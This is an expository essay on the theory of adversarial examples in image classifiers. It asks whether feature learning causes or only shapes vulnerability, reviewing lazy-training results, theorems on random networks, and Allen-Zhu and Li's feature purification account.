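# Does feature learning cause adversarial vulnerability or only shape it?

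## The question and the ideas it depends on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class is unchanged. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two images look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, labelled the altered one a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records.

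The shift causes errors because of its direction. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and moved the pixel in the direction that raised it. Their explanation starts with a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, so the change grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. They tested this on logistic regression, a model of this kind, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

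Neural networks learn internal features in their hidden units, which logistic regression lacks. Several explanations attribute the networks' adversarial vulnerability to these features. Researchers disagree about whether the features cause the vulnerability, or whether it has other causes and the features only determine which small changes to an input fool the network.

### Attack, robust accuracy and adversarial training

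The perturbation radius is the maximum size of the attacker's change, as measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

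Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius, and robust error is the rest. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers report accuracy under particular attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the radius after each one. A stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed, so the measured accuracy can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it.

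Clean training is ordinary training on unperturbed data: it looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training trains on inputs perturbed to fool the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over w of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

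Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, y for the true label and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, so each update first attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed inputs. Training on random noise is much less effective. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random shifts of the same size, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, whereas training on their one-step attack reduced that error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

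Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust of 98 models at radius 8/255, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. Those models were still, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than cleanly trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

### Lazy training and feature learning

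Whether a network acquires features at all depends on how training moves its weights. Write f(x; w) for the output at input x, w₀ for the random starting weights, and g(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at w₀: a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the output changes as that weight changes. Near the start,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x) · (w − w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though usually not in x. In the lazy regime, the weights stay so close to their initial values that this approximation remains accurate throughout training. The entries of g(x) then act as fixed features. The architecture and random initialization determine these features, and training only sets how much each one counts.

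The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how similar two inputs are by these features:

Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

A lazy network trained to the end on squared error, with its starting output subtracted, makes the same predictions as a kernel machine, a model that predicts from similarities to its training examples. Its predictions are f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y, where Θ is the kernel that measures similarity, X is the training inputs and Y is their labels. The labels affect how the model combines the similarities but not the similarities themselves. In this sense, a model with a fixed kernel learns no features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) tested this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, using image networks they had forced into the lazy regime. On average, 100% of the hidden units responded to the same inputs after training as before.

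In the feature-learning regime, a network's hidden representation changes substantially to fit the task, and the kernel changes with it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that this can greatly reduce the data the network needs when the starting kernel is poorly suited to the task.

Rescaling a network's output can move it between the regimes. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained the model α[f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)] and varied α. To fit labels of size 1, the unscaled output has to change by only about 1/α, so the weights move by about 1/α. The linear term of the expansion then contributes α × 1/α = 1. The next term grows with the square of the movement and contributes α × 1/α² = 1/α. For large α, only the linear term matters, and training is lazy.

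The same arithmetic applies to width. Suppose a network's output is a sum over m hidden units times some multiplier, and every unit moves by an amount d in a direction that helps. The output then changes by roughly the multiplier × m × d. If the multiplier is 1/√m, changing the output by 1 requires a d of only about 1/√m, which shrinks toward zero as the network widens. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) includes this distance in its definition of the lazy regime. If the multiplier is 1/m, d must stay near 1 at any width, so infinite width does not by itself make a network lazy, as *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses. Geiger and colleagues used networks that already had the 1/√m multiplier and found the crossover at an α of about 1/√m, which makes the combined multiplier about 1/m.

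*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) connects the two descriptions. In a layer of width n whose activations have total length about √n, the first neglected term of the expansion has size ‖Δh‖²/n, where Δh is the change in the layer's activations. That term disappears exactly when the activations change little relative to their total length. At infinite width, a network is therefore either a fixed kernel machine or a feature learner. At finite width, there is a smooth range between the two, and practical networks fall somewhere within it.

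St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that in very wide networks the change in each hidden unit vanishes but the combined change across the layer does not. This fits the arithmetic above, since m changes of size 1/√m form a vector of length 1. So a lazy network has "no learned features" in the sense that no single unit comes to detect anything new, even though the hidden layer as a whole shifts.

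### Three meanings of "feature"

A *learned feature* is a direction, in the input or in a layer's activations, that a hidden unit comes to detect through training. Chizat and colleagues illustrated this with a small example. They generated data from a "teacher" network with three hidden units, then trained a "student" network with twenty hidden units on that data. When the student's weights started small, its units turned towards the directions of the teacher's three units. With large initial weights, the student's units hardly moved and never aligned with those directions, although the student still fitted the training data.

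A *data feature* is a pattern in the data that predicts the label, whether or not a given network uses it. It is non-robust if small perturbations can reverse it. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, and each pixel is brighter than average by 0.01 in pictures of planes and darker by 0.01 in pictures of cars, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single pixel barely helps predict the label. But the sum of all the pixels' deviations from average brightness has a mean of +100 for planes and −100 for cars, with a standard deviation of 20, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who darkens every pixel of a plane by 0.02, which is within a radius of 8/255 (about 0.03), moves the sum from about +100 to about −100.

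A *kernel feature* is one component of a kernel machine's prediction. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, obtain these components by splitting the matrix of similarities between training examples, Θ(X, X), into its eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. The i-th component is

fᵢ(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y,

and the components add up to the full prediction. For networks that separate cars from planes in CIFAR-10, the fourth appeared to track an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges.

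Much of the disagreement about adversarial examples comes from switching between these meanings of "feature". Tsilivis and Kempe note that most authors use "features" to mean hidden-unit activations, although the usual formal definition covers any function of the input. A lazy network has kernel features and can exploit the pixel sum just described, so it may well depend on non-robust data features without having learned any features in the first sense.

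### Necessary, sufficient or shaping

"Does feature learning cause adversarial vulnerability?" is too loose to test as it stands because it contains three claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

Necessity is the claim that vulnerability disappears when a network learns no features. Testing it means holding the features fixed and looking for a model that is both accurate and robust. The model must be accurate because a classifier that gives every image the same label is immune to perturbation but useless. This requirement complicates comparisons, since robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In Chizat and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a widened version of the network VGG-11 reached 89.7% on test images with normal training but 61.7% when linearized, so the linearized version had a much lower ceiling on robust accuracy. Fixed features don't always reduce accuracy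 this much. Other methods that learn no representation scored 82.3% and 84.2%, and Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks mostly did better in the lazy regime, where features barely change during training. If fixed-feature models are vulnerable, the necessity claim is false, but learned features could still cause vulnerability in the networks that have them.

Sufficiency is the claim that clean feature learning produces vulnerability even where a robust solution exists. The condition is needed because on a task that no classifier can solve robustly, every training method produces a vulnerable classifier. The most direct tests therefore use artificial data for which researchers can write down a robust network in advance and then check whether gradient descent finds it. The evidence for natural images is less direct. Adversarially trained networks reach 75% robust accuracy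 on CIFAR-10, whereas standard attacks fool ordinary networks almost every time. Clean training therefore misses robust solutions that exist, but this doesn't establish that the features it learns are the reason.

A weaker claim is that feature learning shapes vulnerability, meaning that it determines the direction of successful perturbations, how large they must be, and how well they transfer from one model to another. This could be true even if the other two claims are false. Researchers can test it by training lazy and feature-learning networks on the same data, then comparing the angle between their perturbations, the smallest perturbation that changes each network's answer, and how often an attack made for one network also works on the other.

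Researchers disagree about the source of adversarial vulnerability. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, distinguish the random initialization, the training algorithm and the data. Those who stress initialization hold that random weights make a network vulnerable before it has learned anything. Allen-Zhu and Li instead attribute vulnerability to training. In their feature purification account, clean training adds a dense mixture, a small sum of very many feature directions, to each hidden unit's main feature, and adversarial training removes this mixture. In the feature averaging account, vulnerability also comes from training. Gradient descent has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends toward some of the many solutions that fit the data, and this bias gives one hidden unit an average of several useful features.

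Another account attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and one feature can spuriously activate another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be a primary cause. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute vulnerability to the data, arguing that networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that such patterns matter and adds a class of adversarial examples, called "adversarial bugs", that do not directly use them.

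## The view that networks are vulnerable before they learn any features

Before training, a network's weights are random and its hidden units have not learned to detect anything. If small perturbations can already flip the network's predictions, vulnerability does not require learned features. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that such perturbations exist for most random ReLU networks whose layers are each much narrower than the one before. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem shows that for most inputs x with d values, some point at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from x gets the opposite label, and an attacker can reach it by following the gradient of the output.

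Daniely and Shacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, whereas in several earlier theorems, adversarial examples result from the distribution of the data. Those theorems assumed, for instance, that inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and showed that any classifier dividing them into sizeable classes must have adversarial examples. The theorem of Daniely and Shacham also covers tasks that some classifier can solve robustly. Daniely and Shacham consider these the interesting cases, because adversarial examples are puzzling only if people can do the same task without being fooled by them.

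### Why one small step is enough

For two-layer networks, a single gradient step suffices, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. The reason is that the network's output is small compared with its gradient. Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₛ aₛ max(0, wₛ · x),

whose sign is the predicted class. Each output weight aₛ is +1 or −1 at random, the entries of each wₛ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the input x has length 1.

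Each sum wₛ · x then follows a standard normal distribution. It is negative half the time, and the unit then outputs zero, so the mean square of a unit's output is 1/2. Because the signs aₛ are random, the m terms mostly cancel, and the typical size of their total grows only like √m, which the multiplier 1/√m offsets. The output f(x) is therefore roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(1/2), or about 0.7, whatever the values of m and d.

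The gradient with respect to the input is

∇f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ wₛ, summed over the units that are active at x.

Each wₛ has a squared length of about d, and about half the units are active, so the gradient has a squared length of about d/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072, so the gradient's length is about √1,536, or 39. If the gradient stayed constant along the way, the output would reach zero after a step of 0.7/39 ≈ 0.018, or 1/√d, which is less than 2% of the input's length. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this step changes a typical pixel value by about 0.009, or a little over 2 levels on the 0–255 scale.

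High-dimensional geometry explains the mismatch. A ReLU network without constant terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, so its output depends on how well the input lines up with the gradient. Before training, the gradient points in a nearly random direction, and in 3,072 dimensions a given input is almost perpendicular to a random direction, with a cosine of typically about 1/55. An attacker who moves straight along the gradient therefore gets about 55 times as much effect per unit of length as the input does.

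The gradient also has to stay nearly constant during the step. In a ReLU network, it changes only when units switch on or off. A step of length 0.018 changes each sum wₛ · x by about 0.018, so only units whose sum was already that close to zero can switch. For a step in a fixed direction perpendicular to x, about 0.6% of the units switch, which changes the gradient by a vector of length about 4, a tenth of the gradient's length. The true change in output differs from the linear estimate by at most the step's length times the largest change in the gradient during the step, so a step a little longer than 0.018 is enough.

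This estimate isn't a proof, because the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the gradient's change in all directions at once, which for ReLU units requires a width between roughly d log² d and exp(d^0.24). In their experiments on random two-layer networks, when the width and the input dimension both exceeded 50, one gradient step flipped the output's sign for every input tried. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though they had to be larger.

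### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. It also showed that if the depth grows at least as fast as d³ and the layers are wide enough, a random ReLU network computes almost the same value for every input of a given length. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but only because it gives every input the same label.

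Infinite width matters more here because in that limit lazy training turns a network into an exact kernel machine. Earlier proofs held only up to a certain width, which left open whether exponentially wide networks might be safe. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) showed that these networks are vulnerable too. Their result has no upper limit on width, includes the infinite-width limit, and covers a broad range of activation functions. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input.

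Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d also flips the output of random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions. This distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a step of that order. Their proof assumes that every layer, including the input, has a number of channels per position at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions, and that this number doesn't grow much from layer to layer. Standard networks expand a photograph's three colour channels to dozens in the first layer, so the theorem does not directly describe them.

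### Training that stays close to the random start

An untrained network classifies no better than chance. Flipping its output shows that it is sensitive, but an attacker gains little from fooling a classifier that is already wrong half the time. To refute the claim that vulnerability requires feature learning, one needs a network that is accurate without learned features and still easy to fool.

Wang and colleagues supplied this step for two-layer ReLU networks of the form above, with the output weights aₛ fixed and inputs of length 1. They call such a network lazy if training has moved every hidden unit's weight vector by at most C/√m, where C is a constant. Their theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). For any given input, with high probability over the random initialization, moving the input by one gradient step of length about 1/√d flips the prediction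 of every lazy network. So for any distribution of inputs of length 1, every lazy network has a robust error of at least 0.9 at a radius of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds whatever the labels are, because if two nearby inputs share a true class and get opposite predictions, one of the predictions is wrong.

The proof follows the untrained case and checks how much lazy training can alter each quantity:

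- **The output.** Moving every unit's weights by at most C/√m changes the output by at most C, so it stays of order 1.
- **The gradient.** The movement of the weights changes the gradient directly by at most C. Training can also switch units on or off at a given input, but only those whose sum started within about C/√m of zero, and there are only about √m of these. The gradient's length stays of order √d.
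- **The gradient's change over the step.** Few units switch when the input moves by about 1/√d, even after the weights have moved, so this change remains small compared with √d.

The network would need a far larger output or a far smaller gradient to resist a perturbation much larger than 1/√d, but lazy training can change each by only a constant amount.

These bounds hold for all lazy networks at once, however training chose the weights, so any lazy network that an algorithm finds is vulnerable. This includes networks found by adversarial training, provided that the weights stay within the allowed distance, because no network within that distance is robust. Wang and colleagues point out that their theorem may contradict an assumption in an earlier proof that adversarial training converges in the lazy regime, namely that a robust network exists there. The theorem also extends to some networks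 outside the lazy regime. Multiplying all the hidden weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so any network that such a rescaling would make lazy is vulnerable too.

The required widths are impractical, however. For d = 3,072, the lower limit d^2.4 is about 230 million units. If the unspecified constant in the upper limit is 1, that limit is exp(d^0.24), or only about 960 units, and no width satisfies both conditions until d reaches about 3 million, the number of values in a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The theorem therefore describes what happens as d grows very large, and only experiments can show whether the same holds at ordinary sizes.

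Wang and colleagues ran such experiments on handwritten 0s and 1s, using images of d = 25 to 784 pixels and networks of 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units. They stopped training if any unit's weights moved too far. All the networks had test errors below 1%, yet the smallest gradient step that flipped their predictions, relative to the input's norm, shrank roughly as 1/√d. In a second experiment, they trained networks of width 1,000 adversarially and pulled the weights back into the allowed region after every update. Robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation radius slightly exceeded 5/√d, but it recovered at a fixed radius when they let the weights move further. These results are good evidence against the necessity claim, at least for an easy task and this kind of initialization. One objection is that the vulnerability may come from the random starting weights rather than from keeping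 the features fixed.

The evidence is less direct for ordinary training, which is not confined to the lazy region. Daniely and Shacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd, with images scaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, they found an adversarial example within a few units, close to the distance of about 1 that the theory gives for random weights.

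Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that for many standard architectures with random weights, the effect of a perturbation with a fixed size per pixel grows as √d, where d is the input dimension. In their experiments, vulnerability still grew with image size after both ordinary and adversarial training, but this growth faded and eventually vanished as they penalized large gradients more strongly. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggested that networks may revert to the behaviour of random ones away from the training data. Yet some of the vulnerability clearly arose during training, because when they continued training after the loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy improved slightly while robustness fell sharply.

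### Is local linearity to blame?

These theorems formalize an older hypothesis. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier work had suggested that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. Designers choose units such as ReLUs partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same property makes these networks vulnerable to small perturbations. As evidence, they compared ordinary networks with a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near certain stored points. Under their one-step attack on handwritten digits, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary network.

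Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected one part of the hypothesis, the prediction that a perturbation's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Standard initialization makes the average weight shrink as 1/√n, so the effect grows only as √n.

Linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile, though. For a linear classifier with weight vector w and no constant term, the distance from x to the decision boundary is ‖x‖ |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and w. Random weights give a |cos θ| of about 1/√d, so the boundary is very close to x. If training gave a value of 0.5, the attacker would have to move x by half its own length. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raised a related objection to Goodfellow and colleagues, that linear models have no adversarial examples for some classes of images. In that account, adversarial examples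 arise when the decision boundary lies tilted close to the data, and strong regularization reduces the problem. Random networks are fragile because their gradients are both nearly constant and badly aligned with the input, and lazy training can do little to improve the alignment.

Adversarial examples don't require near-linearity either. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a proof based on symmetry instead. Suppose every activation function is odd, so that negating the input negates the network's output. Then as many rotated versions of an input get a positive output as a negative one. In high dimensions, any set containing half of the rotations is close to almost all the others, so nearly every rotated version is near an input whose output has the opposite sign. If the first layer is random, the same is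 very likely true of the original input. The later layers can be arbitrarily deep and nonlinear, as long as they are independent of the first. The proof doesn't show how to find the nearby input, but near-linearity explains why a single gradient step finds it.

### Why attacks transfer

The account from random weights does little to explain why attacks often transfer between networks. Two networks that start from independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients. In the worked example, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.018. A step of 0.018 along the first network's gradient therefore changes the second network's output by only about 39 × 0.018 × 0.018 ≈ 0.013, compared with a typical output of 0.7, and would flip its prediction for fewer than 1% of inputs. Lazy training barely changes this in the setting of Wang and colleagues' theorem, because it adds only a component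 of constant length to a gradient whose length is of order √d.

Bubeck and colleagues found a perturbation that works across inputs. In a random two-layer ReLU network, the direction Σ aₛwₛ, summed over all the hidden units, can replace the gradient as the attack direction at any input. About half of the units are active at each input, so this direction has a cosine of about 0.7 with the gradient, and the attacker needs a step only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient. But the direction is built from that network's own random weights, so it does not work against a network initialized with different random weights.

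By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues note that an adversarial example made for one trained network often fools others with different architectures or separate training sets, and that these networks often agree on the wrong answer. They suggest that the networks all come to resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier trained on the same digits. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network. Independent random weights cannot produce such agreement, so it must come from what the models learned from the data.

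## The view that training adds a weak mixture to every learned feature

Independently trained networks would share adversarial examples if training gave each of them the same weakness. Allen-Zhu and Li described such a weakness in *Feature Purification* (2020). In their theory, clean training gives each hidden unit one useful feature plus a dense mixture, made up of tiny amounts of nearly every other feature in the data. The mixture barely affects the network's output on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can align a perturbation with it. Adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the main feature largely unchanged, which is why the process is called purification.

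Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for artificial data on which a robust network exists. Their theory is therefore relevant to the claim that clean feature learning is sufficient to produce vulnerability even when a robust solution is available.

### Data that contain a few features at a time

The data follow a sparse-coding model, a standard way to describe images and text. Each input x is a list of d numbers of the form

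x = Mz + ξ.

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are the data features, which here are perpendicular unit vectors. The vector z gives the amount of each feature in the input, and ξ is random noise. The model is sparse because only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k much smaller than d. A small patch of a photograph is roughly similar, since a few edges from a large set of possible edges can describe it.

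The nonzero entries of z are independent, are as likely to be negative as positive, and have sizes between 1/√k and 1. Most are close to 1/√k, which gives Mz a length of about 1. The label is

y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩),

where ⟨w*, z⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The entries of w* are fixed and all have a size of order 1, so every feature has some bearing on the label. The sum has about k nonzero terms of size 1/√k with random signs, and its typical size is therefore about 1.

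If d = 10,000 and k = d^0.36 ≈ 28, then, ignoring constant factors, each input contains about 28 of the 10,000 features, each typically with a size of 0.19.

A linear classifier can learn this task, since ⟨Mw*, x⟩ equals ⟨w*, z⟩ apart from noise. But its gradient, Mw*, has length √d = 100, so a perturbation of length 0.01 cancels a signal of size 1. This perturbation changes each feature by only 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes add up. Almost all of them are in features that the input doesn't contain.

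A ReLU unit can filter out such changes if it has a threshold, a constant subtracted from its weighted sum so that it outputs zero until the input contains enough of its feature. If each feature has one unit, with a threshold at half the typical feature size, only the 28 units whose features are present respond. The attacker does best by spreading a perturbation of length τ over those 28 features, which changes the output by about √k × τ. This change reaches 1 when τ = 1/√k ≈ 0.19. At that radius the attacker could also erase a typical feature or insert an absent one, so no classifier could be expected to do much better. The network with one pure unit per feature is therefore robust up to a radius nearly 20 times the linear classifier's.

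### How clean training misses the robust solution

Allen-Zhu and Li ask whether gradient descent finds this network. Their learner has two layers:

f(x) = Σᵢ [max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − max(0, −⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b)].

Each unit outputs zero while ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ lies between −b and b. Outside that range, its output has the same sign as ⟨wᵢ, x⟩. The hidden weights start small and random, and gradient descent trains them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Allen-Zhu and Li increase the threshold b on a hand-set schedule instead of training it.

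In the first phase of training, each unit learns at most one feature. A unit's random starting weights overlap slightly with all 10,000 feature directions, and by chance a little more with one than with the rest. As the threshold rises, the unit increasingly responds only to inputs that contain that feature, and those inputs push its weights further towards it. With enough units, every feature has some that start out overlapping most with it. By the end of this phase, the main feature dominates the unit's weights, and little of the random start remains. This is feature learning in the strict sense, far outside the lazy regime.

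The mixtures build up in the second phase. Apart from a factor that depends on the loss, each step of gradient descent moves a unit's weights by the average of y·x over the inputs at which the unit is active, counting the others as zero. This average has one large component and many small ones:

- **The unit's own feature.** It is present in a share k/d of inputs, with a size of 1/√k. Because it is one of k terms that decide the label, its contribution has the same sign as the label only slightly more often than not, by a margin of about 1/√k. The product of these three numbers is 1/d, or 0.0001.
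- **Each other feature.** It predicts the label equally well, so its average over all inputs would also be 1/d. But the unit is active on only a share k/d of inputs, and this reduces the component to k/d², or about 0.0000003.

The ratio of the small components to the large one is k/d, about 0.003. Each small component takes its sign from the matching entry of w*, so together they form a multiple of Mw*. A unit that has learned feature j therefore ends up with weights of roughly

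wᵢ ≈ w*ⱼ Mⱼ + (k/d) Mw*.

The second term, the dense mixture, points in the same direction as the gradient of the linear classifier, so each hidden unit contains a faint copy of that classifier. In the example, the mixture has length k/√d ≈ 0.28, compared with about 1 for the main feature.

The mixture never increases the loss on clean data. On a clean input, it adds (k/d)⟨w*, z⟩, or about 0.003, to each active unit's weighted sum. Over 28 active units this totals 0.08, while the signal is about 1. The addition also has the correct sign, because ⟨w*, z⟩ determines the label. Microsoft Research's summary of the work describes the mixture as highly correlated with the average of the inputs but only weakly correlated with any particular input.

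More data would not remove the mixture, because it is part of the average gradient over the whole distribution and would appear even with infinitely many examples. The theory therefore differs from overfitting explanations, in which a network is fragile because it was trained on too few examples to determine the right function.

Weight decay fails to remove the mixture for a related reason. Every gradient step adds the main feature and the mixture to a unit's weight vector in the same proportion, and weight decay shrinks the whole vector, so their ratio stays the same. A penalty strong enough to eliminate the mixture would also eliminate the feature.

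### What the theorems establish

Theorem 5.1 in *Feature Purification* shows that clean training reaches nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs from the same distribution, using numbers of units and training examples that grow only polynomially in d.

By Theorem 5.2, the same network has a robust error close to 1 once the ℓ2 perturbation radius exceeds about √d/k², up to logarithmic factors. The attacker can simply move x against its label along Mw*, without using the network's gradient or any search.

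By Theorem 5.3, adversarial training makes the network robust to every perturbation within an ℓ2 radius slightly below 1/√k, even if training uses only a one-step gradient attack. Another theorem in the paper shows that certain fixed-feature models, including this network's neural tangent kernel, cannot match this robustness.

The example shows where the two radii come from. Take a perturbation of length τ = 0.19 along Mw*, directed against the label. It changes each feature by τ/√d ≈ 0.0019. The 28 active units respond to this change through their main features and through their mixtures:

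| Part of the weights | Contribution to the output on a clean input | Change under the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Main features | 1 | kτ/√d ≈ −0.05 |
| Dense mixtures | k²/d ≈ 0.08 | k²τ/√d ≈ −1.4 |

(The signs in the last column are for an input whose label is +1.)

The mixtures make each active unit sensitive to the 9,999 other features as well as its own, and the perturbation changes the sign of the output. Without them, each active unit would be sensitive only to its own feature, and the perturbation would have almost no effect.

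The proof of Theorem 5.2 gives the same scaling. The output falls by about k²τ/√d, which reaches 1 when τ is √d/k² ≈ 0.13. This is below the radius of 0.19 at which even a pure network breaks down. The first radius, √d/k², is smaller than the pure network's, 1/√k, only if k exceeds d^(1/3), which is about 22 in this example. With fewer features per input, clean training still produces mixtures, but they are too weak to matter at a radius that the pure network could withstand.

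The gradient calculation also explains why adversarial training works. Adversarial training averages y·(x + δ) over the inputs at which a unit is active. While the mixtures are large, the attack δ has a substantial component along Mw* that points against the label. If the whole perturbation lies along that direction, it pushes the mixture down √d × τ ≈ 19 times as hard as the clean data push it up, but weakens the push towards the unit's main feature by only about 5%. Once the mixtures are small, the attacker gains more by targeting the features that are present, so the downward push fades. Random noise of the same length would not have this effect, because it is as likely to point with the label as against it, so its average contribution is zero.

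### Feature learning helps before it hurts

In the example, clean feature learning makes the network roughly 13 times harder to fool, which complicates any simple claim that feature learning causes the vulnerability. A perturbation of length 0.01 fools the linear classifier. Random two-layer networks are no more robust, since the perturbation needed to fool them typically has length 1/√d, which is also 0.01 for an input of length 1. The cleanly trained ReLU network withstands perturbations up to about 0.13. Its remaining weakness comes from the part of the weights that still resembles a linear classifier.

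Allen-Zhu and Li still support the sufficiency claim for this kind of data. A robust network exists and adversarial training finds it, but clean training does not, even with unlimited data. However, they attribute the vulnerability to the weak mixture that gradient descent adds to the learned features as a by-product. The features themselves are nearly the same in the fragile and robust networks.

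The gap between those two networks is also narrow in the example. The ratio of their radii is k^1.5/√d, or about 1.4 for d = 10,000. With k = d^0.36, the ratio grows as d^0.04 and reaches only about 2 at d = 100 million. A larger k widens the gap, but the proof that adversarial training works better covers only a limited range of k. The ignored constants could easily exceed a factor of 1.4, so the example illustrates the mechanism but cannot predict how much more robust a real network would become.

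### The evidence from CIFAR-10

The difference on real images is far larger. Standard attacks fool CIFAR-10 networks trained only on clean images almost every time, but the best adversarially trained networks resist them on about three-quarters of images.

This contrast is weak evidence about the cause of adversarial vulnerability, because every account in this debate must be consistent with it. The loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training even fits the theory poorly, because purification in the sparse-coding model barely reduces accuracy on clean data. The mixtures contribute only 0.08 to an output of about 1.

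Comparing weights tests the theory more directly. If clean training learns the right features and adversarial training only cleans them up, a unit's weights should change a lot during clean training and little during the adversarial training that follows. Allen-Zhu and Li measure this with the cosine of the angle between weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Under their thresholds, the cosine should be below about 0.2 between a unit's random initial weights and its cleanly trained weights, and above about 0.8 between its cleanly trained and adversarially trained weights. They report that their CIFAR-10 networks follow this pattern.

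In the worked example, the theory predicts a cosine of about 0.96 between the weights with and without the mixture. A cosine of 0.8 allows a much larger change, because the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is then 0.6 times as long as the whole new vector. The comparison is good evidence that adversarial training keeps most of what clean training learned. It cannot show that the part removed was a dense mixture, because removing something else of similar size would produce the same cosine.

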